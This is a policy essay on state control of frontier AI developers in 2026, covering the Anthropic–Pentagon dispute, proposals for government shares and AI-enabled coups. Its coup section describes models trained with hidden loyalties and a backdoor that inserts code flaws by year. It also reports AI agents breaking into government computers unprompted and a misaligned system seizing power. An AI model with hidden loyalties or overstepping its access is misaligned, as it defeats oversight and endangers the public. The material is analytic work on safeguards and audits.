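The most successful prediction, right about both the result and the reason, is that AI's hacking ability would lead the state to get involved. In *AI 2027*, officials value Agent-2 because thousands of copies can search for software flaws faster than defenders can respond. Aschenbrenner had also named autonomous hacking as a possible cause of alarm. By June 2026, about eight months before the equivalent scene in *AI 2027*, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Fear of the same ability led to the order against Fable 5.

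Kokotajlo and colleagues were also largely right that the US government would prefer contracting with AI companies to owning them. In their scenario, advisers fear that nationalisation would ruin a productive company, and the real administration has praised cooperation with industry. However, The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", which suggests that some politicians want to keep the option open.

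Several other matches are weaker than they look:

- *The Defense Production Act.* In *AI 2027*, the government uses the Act to move compute from trailing companies to the leader. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened a leading company with it over contract terms. The fictional use also depends on Congress renewing the Act's main powers.
- *Foreign employees.* Foreigners lose access to models in the story because of Chinese espionage. Anthropic's foreign staff briefly lost access because an export order covered every foreigner.
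- *A national project.* Dubach notes that the administration compared its Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project. But the programme put government laboratories to work on AI for science and did not merge any developers.
- *China's developers.* In *AI 2027*, Beijing begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026 and gradually brings the best researchers together under one company. The real government has restricted researchers' travel, which may look like a first step. But it did so to keep them and their knowledge in China, and Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek remain separate companies.

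Agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their authors read one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for example, bases its American national project on accounts by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Officials read scenarios too. Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox, so if the White House sets up an oversight committee like the one in that scenario, it may have got the idea there.

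Of the written scenarios, Critch and Tsimerman's civil war has the most superficial resemblance to the 2026 disputes. Both involve a clash between a company and its own government over the use of force. But in the scenario, robotics companies want to use weapons without the government's permission, while Anthropic refused to let the government use its model in fully autonomous weapons.

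## Could a developer resist or overpower a government?

No developer today is close to being self-sufficient enough to fight its government, as the companies in Critch and Tsimerman's story do. Companies that oppose a government go to court, refuse sales, appeal to the public or pay for election campaigns. These methods have sometimes limited a government's actions against a company but have seldom changed the government's aims.

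### Lawsuits and refusals

Anthropic's lawsuits stopped the government-wide ban but left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence unless we know how many similar requests for rehearing the court turned down. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy its products.

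Anthropic has shown that a large developer can refuse the Pentagon and survive. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is a broader restriction than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. The shares peaked at $115.10 on the first day and fell to within 50 cents of the $83 offer price early on the second. They had begun falling before Michael spoke, so his comments may have had little effect, but a listed company has to worry about how officials' public comments could affect its share price.

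The military did not lose access to Claude as soon as Anthropic refused. If a developer cannot switch off the copies a customer is already running, it can only withhold newer versions.

Refusing also achieves less when a rival will take the work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven, after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

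### Public opinion, staff and elections

An AI company that wants the government to leave it alone can expect little support from voters. In November's NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). This distrust of AI helps a company that asks for limits on the technology, as Anthropic does, though perhaps less when the government cites national security. When Apple refused to help unlock the San Bernardino attacker's phone in 2016, a Pew survey found that 51 per cent of Americans thought it should help and 38 per cent thought it should not.

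Employees have had more success against their own companies than against governments. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation. Employees had objected after the group helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. A government that took over a laboratory would also risk losing employees, but threatening to join a rival would give them little leverage if the government controlled the rivals too.

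Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections. Public First, which Amodei and other supporters of regulation fund, spent more than $63 million. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress, 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so those figures mostly reflect how each group chose its races. In the primary that Bores lost, Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Elon Musk put about $224 million into Texas, where Republicans lost nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

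Winning candidates do not always side with their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Money is more useful for blocking bills, which normally need 60 votes to pass the Senate, but that obstacle also applies to laws the industry wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although much of the industry supported the ban. Influence in Congress also does little against an order like the one on Fable 5, which needed no vote.

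### Leaving the country or finding another buyer

Manus tried to escape Chinese control by moving to Singapore, but Beijing still undid its sale. An American developer would find moving harder because its data centres would stay behind and the Commerce Department could try to treat the transfer of its model weights as an export.

A developer can sometimes resist a government more effectively by leaving a foreign market than by leaving its home country. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in protest at a bill that would make it pay publishers, and the government amended the bill. Google had less success in China. In 2010 it stopped censoring its search results there and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, but the government kept its rules and Google lost most of its Chinese users. China had its own search engine, Baidu, and its government was not very concerned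 about losing Google. If these cases are a guide, a threat to withdraw a frontier model should work best against countries that have no good substitute.

Foreign governments can replace some of the revenue a developer loses at home, but in June 2026 they and all other foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's newest models. The company's most useful alternative buyer has been another part of the US government. A developer is best able to resist when some officials want its product enough to argue with the others. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software flaws, and the National Security Agency was already using it.

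### Are technology companies powers in their own right?

In 2021 Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that states had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years, but that a handful of the largest technology companies now rivalled them for geopolitical influence. He called such a world "technopolar".

The best example in Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* is Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. Starlink kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022, but Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. According to Bremmer, even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind. Presidents and defence ministers normally make such decisions. The Pentagon responded by signing its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, which gave it a say it had previously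 lacked.

Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor of international relations, argued in 2021 that companies depend on rules that governments make and enforce (extracts in Boston Global Forum, *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*, 2021). For example, the Chinese company Huawei suddenly lost access to chips it needed when a government blocked their sale. States also control the legitimate use of force, and people turn to them in an emergency. Walt's argument applies more strongly to frontier developers than to the social networks of 2021, because frontier developers need far more electricity and advanced chips. They also need courts to enforce contracts worth tens of billions of dollars and protection from foreign spies.

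Governments can depend on companies too. When Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a quarrel in June 2025, Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. Officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and reportedly found most of them too important to cancel.

In 2025, Bremmer accepted part of the case for states, writing that AI and other frontier technologies cannot grow without state support, so some tech leaders now want to influence the state instead of escaping it. This version of his argument is more convincing, because a company that helps run a government doesn't need to defeat it. But that influence can be fragile. Bremmer's main example was Musk, who had spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win in 2024 and received a powerful role in the administration. Musk left that role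 within weeks of the article, and the quarrel over his contracts began a few days later.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Walt's argument assumes that a state can rely on people to enforce its decisions, but those people can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, so that a person seizing power no longer needed their cooperation.

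A plot becomes more dangerous as the number of people it needs falls, because it is less likely to be exposed. If each person who knows about a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. If only five people are needed because AI does the rest of the work, the chance is about 95 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that people act independently, and real people influence one another.

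Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could concentrate power:

- *Open loyalty to a leader.* Military or government systems could follow one person's orders where human staff would have refused an illegal one.
- *Hidden loyalty.* Someone with control over training could make a model serve a particular person secretly while it appears to obey the law. If AI does most of the work of building the next model, it might pass the loyalty on.
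- *Exclusive access.* A few people could use a much more capable system for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks before anyone else has a comparable one.

There is some evidence that a hidden loyalty could survive ordinary testing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a model they had trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the experiment tested only a narrow behaviour, and a loyalty that guided a model sensibly through a political crisis would be much harder to build.

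### Company leaders and heads of state

The argument applies to anyone who controls powerful AI systems, whether in a company or a government, though a developer's chief executive and a president would start with different advantages.

| | Chief executive of a developer | Head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | None, unless the military adopts the company's systems or the company builds its own | Already commands the armed forces |
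| Ability to shape a model | Direct authority over the people who train it | Needs help from a developer or a government laboratory |
| Route to exclusive access | Keeping a new model for internal use | A secret programme or emergency order |
| People who could object | Staff, directors, rivals and the government | Officers, officials, courts, legislators and developers |

Moving a powerful system from a company to the state therefore reduces one danger and increases the other. The chief executive loses exclusive access to the system, but the president gains it, and the company can no longer refuse the president's orders. If the company keeps the system, it can still refuse, but outsiders have to trust its leaders.

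The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a mild example of this dilemma. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic ruled out, would be especially useful to a ruler who could not rely on police or soldiers. But a supplier that can train military models to refuse some tasks could also train them to do something worse. The D.C. Circuit's majority upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic although it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Disregarding motives makes some sense when nobody can check them, but it also lets officials exclude a supplier for an honest refusal that might one day protect the public from those officials.

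### Safeguards for both sides

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against misuse by both developers and governments. Each would work better against some threats than others:

- *Shared access.* Legislators, courts and independent experts could get access to the most capable systems, so that no small group had them to itself. Wider access would make it harder for a president or chief executive to gain a secret advantage, but it would also give spies more people to target.
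- *Audits.* Outside experts could test models for hidden loyalties. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden aim that the company had deliberately trained into a model. Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, did not. Useful audits may therefore require access that companies and armed forces would be reluctant to give, and auditors would need it again after each significant update.
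- *Rules on lawful use.* Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including their own executives and the head of state. However, in a constitutional crisis both sides may claim to be acting lawfully, and a model could misjudge who is right. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an American supplier that built in such refusals could also risk exclusion unless Congress or the buyer required them.
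- *Several developers.* If the armed forces bought AI from several companies, one company's hidden loyalty could not control every system. This protects the state from a company better than it protects the public from the state, because officials can choose the suppliers that refuse least.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

The strongest reason to doubt that a company could seize power is that the government controls the police, the army and the electricity supply. Without an armed force of their own, the company's executives could be arrested within hours, however good their plan. This would change if the armed forces came to depend on the company's systems, which is a good reason to watch how quickly the military adopts them. The argument does not apply to a president, who already commands the forces that would have to make the arrest.

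AI systems may also be too unreliable for a plot. OpenAI's agents broke into government computers in 2026 without anyone telling them to, and plotters would struggle to plan around such behaviour. But unreliable AI might make an attempted coup more dangerous for everyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, could then take power for itself, so the government might still fall even if the plotters failed.

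Employees might refuse to help, or expose the plan. Staff at Google and OpenAI have changed company decisions by objecting publicly in large numbers, but building a hidden loyalty into an AI system might take only a few engineers. Resignations can make matters worse if, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, only the people most loyal to the company remain. A worried employee who stays may have a better chance of finding evidence and reporting it.

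No one has used AI to seize a country, so there is no record of how often such attempts succeed. Companies have ruled territory before, but the East India Company, for example, had its own army. National leaders have overthrown their own constitutions much more often. In 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and suspended the courts with the army's support. A head of state who used AI to seize power would therefore have to do less that is unprecedented than a developer's chief executive would. But Fujimori needed that support, and past coups cannot show whether AI could replace it.

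## Should the state own or run frontier AI development?

Distrust of companies is not enough to justify state ownership, because a president with exclusive control of a powerful AI system could be as dangerous as a chief executive with the same control. Supporters of state ownership mainly argue that a state could guard the model weights better and would be freer to slow development. Others would leave development in private hands, or let the state share in it without running it.

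### The main proposals

- *A single state project.* In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects such a project, also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence. A good safety argument comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, who takes no side on centralising. One project could apply one set of rules for when to stop, with no less careful American company waiting to overtake it.
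- *An allied partnership.* Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies could train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. He argues that this could be more legitimate than a project run by one company or one state, and harder to misuse. It would begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects.
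- *Open shareholding.* Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep developers private but let people and governments everywhere buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. His best argument is practical: company law and property rights already exist, while a new international body could take years to set up.
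- *Private certification.* Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed in 2025 that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to be certified would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Specialist bodies could probably update their standards faster than Congress can change a law.
- *Public laboratories.* The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued for AI models that public bodies build and run, so that people have an alternative to products designed for profit. A state might start one cheaply by taking over a developer that had gone bankrupt.
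- *No state control.* Adam Thierer rejects government control of AI altogether, citing the damage to competition and free speech when governments controlled communications.

A country could combine some of these, for example by certifying private developers and running a public laboratory as well.

| | Security of the weights | Safety incentives | Abuse of power | Race with rival states | Sharing of gains |
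|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single state project | Strong protection, but one obvious target | No American rival, but pressure to beat China | President gains exclusive access | Looks most like a weapons programme | Government decides; foreigners may get nothing |
| Allied partnership | Strong protection, but more people with access | Members can agree to wait | Allies may be able to object | Reassures allies more than China | Members share |
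| Open shareholding | Depends on the company and state help | Competition remains unless one company dominates | Company and state can check each other | Rivals could invest but would still compete | Mostly to people with savings |
| Private certification | Depends on the standards | Legal protection rewards good conduct | Company can still refuse the state | Little direct effect | Through shares, prices and taxes |
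| Public laboratories | Depends on public funding | No need for profit | An alternative to private models, under political control | Little effect unless they reach the frontier | Cheap or free public services |
| No state control | Companies protect themselves | Reputation, customers and lawsuits | Weak check on companies | Companies compete freely | Through shares, prices and taxes |

### Guarding the weights

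Some direct evidence supports the security argument for involving the state. A 2024 RAND study set out five levels of protection for model weights. Belfield writes that no company had then reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The study found that keeping out a determined state might be impossible without government help.

A government can help an AI developer without owning it, as it already does at private defence factories. States also lose secrets. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. Those tools, like model weights, were files that anyone could copy, and a month later an attack that used one of them disrupted British hospitals.

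An allied project would have more people and sites to protect. Bostrom makes this objection to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, because its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection. His own proposal has a similar weakness, since he suggests keeping some data centres and weights abroad to discourage the US government from seizing a developer, which would give thieves more sites to target. He also suggests giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that American data centres would stop if enough of those governments objected to a seizure. The Pentagon seems unlikely to rely on a system that other countries could switch off.

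### Who would be willing to stop?

A single set of safety rules helps only if the people in charge are willing to follow it. A project created to beat China would still have a rival even with no American competitors. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. She therefore proposes keeping the people who track China's progress separate from those building AGI. That might prevent false alarms, but if China really was close, the project would still face pressure to be less cautious.

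She also accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would have to wait for scientific breakthroughs, and politicians who had funded it to get AGI first might be unwilling to wait.

Private competition makes it harder for a developer to stop, but Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next training run suggests that stopping is still possible. State ownership does not remove schedule pressure. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after a contractor's engineers had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. The accident is a reason to doubt that removing the profit motive would be enough, though one case cannot show that governments are generally careless.

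Ball's plan tries to encourage caution by offering legal protection to developers that meet a standard. If developers can choose who certifies them, however, certifiers may compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. The government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority, but it would need enough expertise of its own to notice the problem.

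Bostrom does not decide between one leading company and several. A company far ahead of its rivals would have time to test its models, and the government could preserve that lead by restricting competitors' chips or allowing mergers. But this would create a government-protected private monopoly and give up one of the main advantages of private development.

### Would the safeguards restrain a president?

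Hastings-Woodhouse bases her seven safeguards partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. They would work as follows:

- *Reporting.* Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. An emergency channel would carry urgent warnings. A similar American system for critical intelligence cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.
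- *Pauses.* Any technical employee could halt a training run, though a longer pause would need increasingly senior approval. The president could also order a halt.
- *A board.* Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid major steps. The board would need a supermajority to let a model enter training, move to the next stage of training, go into internal use or get access to more systems.
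- *Checks on risk.* Auditors would examine whether the safety methods worked, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe at each step.
- *Crisis planning.* A separate division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for events such as a theft of weights or a threat of war.
- *Verification.* A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were obeying a treaty on AI.
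- *Limits on automated research.* The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over their own development, and people would have to be able to keep up with the work.

These measures are much better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. The board could therefore stop a model that seemed likely to escape, but perhaps not one that worked perfectly for an unlawful purpose. She says the danger of concentrated power needs serious attention, but her paper does not cover it.

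She does want the project to prepare to stop a coup by its own members, possibly through military intervention. That would offer little protection against a president, who commands the military.

The board might also be less independent than it looks, because safeguards that depend on officials refusing a president are weak if he can replace them first. One model for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests having an inspector general audit the project. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later ruled those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

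Secrecy would make outside supervision even harder. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt died. An allied project might do better if its treaty gave other governments a veto over both the models' safety and how members used them. But most of the computers would probably be in the United States, and a president who had already decided to break American law might ignore a treaty too.

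Bostrom's alternative is to divide power so that a company can refuse the government and the government can forbid what the company wants to do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a private developer can refuse the government, although one refusal achieves little when a rival will take the work.

### Would rival states slow down?

Under Bostrom's plan, even China could buy shares in an American developer, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Chinese investors would then gain from the developer's success and have less reason to support sabotage. Bostrom admits that this would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, partly because Washington could still refuse to sell them its best models.

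A more basic difficulty may be that Bostrom's plan depends on foreign ownership, which governments tend to restrict when they regard AI companies as strategic assets. Beijing, for example, reversed Meta's purchase of Manus.

Belfield proposes offering other states access to advanced chips in return for inspections and safety rules. He points out that many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers control. This concentration is good evidence that a few governments could enforce such a bargain, but it doesn't show that China would accept it.

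Allied projects have a mixed record. Intelsat was founded in the 1960s to build a satellite network, and it gave member countries shares and votes largely according to how much they invested in the network and used it. The project worked and members earned a return, but the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival, Intersputnik. An allied AI project might likewise discourage some of its members from building their own systems without much changing the race with China.

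A state-run project could plausibly alarm China more than private companies do, though the argument for this relies mainly on an analogy with nuclear weapons. The difference might be small, because China already treats American developers as a security concern.

### Who would get the gains?

Bostrom argues that shares open to the whole world would spread the gains more equally than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they owned equal parts of a project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92.

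The calculation is sound, but it shows little about who would gain. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the country's publicly traded shares. An American without savings would get an equal share of the state project and nothing directly from open shareholding. A German with a pension fund would gain from open shareholding but have no share of the state project, and a poor farmer in Malawi would probably get nothing from either. Taxes and foreign aid could change all these results, whoever owned the developer.

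### The 2026 debate about government shares

The US government already had a precedent for taking shares in a technology company. In August 2025 it acquired almost 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in subsidies that it had promised but not yet paid. (The figure of $11.1 billion in some accounts includes earlier grants.) The government took no seat on the board. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign, so the company was negotiating under pressure.

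Officials later discussed a different arrangement with AI companies. The companies would give up shares voluntarily, and the returns might pay for a dividend to American households. Altman had raised the idea with Trump in 2025, according to a report by the news site NOTUS summarised in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI* (Thubron, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses using AI.

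State ownership gained support from both left and right in early June. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own 50 per cent of the large AI companies. Days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

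In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in each leading developer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The proposal may be generous, but it would also suit OpenAI better than giving up shares alone, because its rivals would give up the same percentage. That month, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. Trump has since told TIME "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

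No frontier developer has publicly agreed to such a deal. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised about $11 billion in November from investors including Coatue, T. Rowe Price and a group from the United Arab Emirates. It mentions no stake for the US government.

At that valuation, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each person would receive about $7 a year. With Sanders's 50 per cent stake, each would receive about $74. Either stake would have to grow enormously, or the fund would have to hold shares in many more companies, to make up for lost wages.

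The two proposals would also give the state different amounts of control. With ordinary voting shares, a state that owned 50 per cent of a company could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, while a state that owned 5 per cent could block almost nothing.

A developer's financial failure could also leave the state with a large stake. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion amid doubts about spending on AI infrastructure, though it is still very far from bankruptcy. One precedent is General Motors. The US government took about 61 per cent of the carmaker in 2009, kept it running and sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion.

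To create the public laboratories Schneier proposes, the state would have to keep such a company rather than sell it. Public bodies can build AI models, as two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre showed when they released Apertus in 2025. But Apertus was much smaller than the leading private models, so it is weak evidence that a public laboratory could stay at the frontier.

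### Owner, customer and regulator

Suppose the US government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, and a safety order would cut the company's value by a tenth. The government would lose about $6 billion on paper, which might make officials slower to issue the order. If the government had no stake in Anthropic, it would also have a reason to be stricter with Anthropic, because some customers Anthropic lost would move to OpenAI. After an order like the one against Fable 5, nobody could be sure whether officials were protecting the public or the government's investment.

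Altman's plan would reduce this favouritism by giving the government a stake in every leading developer. But it could make matters worse for new companies and for those that publish their model weights, since the government would have a financial reason to protect the established firms from their competition.

The government's interests as a customer would change less. A 5 per cent owner gets back at most five cents of each extra dollar it pays the company, so the Pentagon would still want low prices. It would also still want as few restrictions as possible on its use of the models. The greater danger is that officials would choose a supplier because the government owned part of it.

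Governments already have some financial interest in the companies they regulate. The US government taxes most corporate profits at 21 per cent, which is far more than a 5 per cent shareholder would receive. But a tax on all companies gives officials little reason to favour one American developer over another, whereas owning shares in one developer gives them a reason to favour it. Taxation is therefore a simpler way to share the gains, at least once developers make large taxable profits.

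Non-voting shares, which Kalash recommends, would prevent officials from using votes to run the company. They would not remove the government's incentive to be lenient, because it would still lose money when the share price fell. A shareholder without a board seat can also influence a company through the terms of the deal. The Intel agreement lets the government buy another 5 per cent cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business, which discourages Intel from selling it.

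A separate fund would deal with more of the problem. Its managers could be independent of the regulators and of the officials who buy AI, and it could hold shares in so many companies that no single order would matter much to the fund. Norway's oil fund works partly because it invests only abroad, so the companies it invests in are regulated mainly by other governments. An American fund meant to share the profits of American AI could not follow that rule.

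Paying the returns directly to households would create another difficulty. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2018 its voters elected a governor who had promised larger payments. If Americans came to expect an AI dividend, they might vote against safety rules that reduced it, even if Congress had carefully separated the fund from the regulators.
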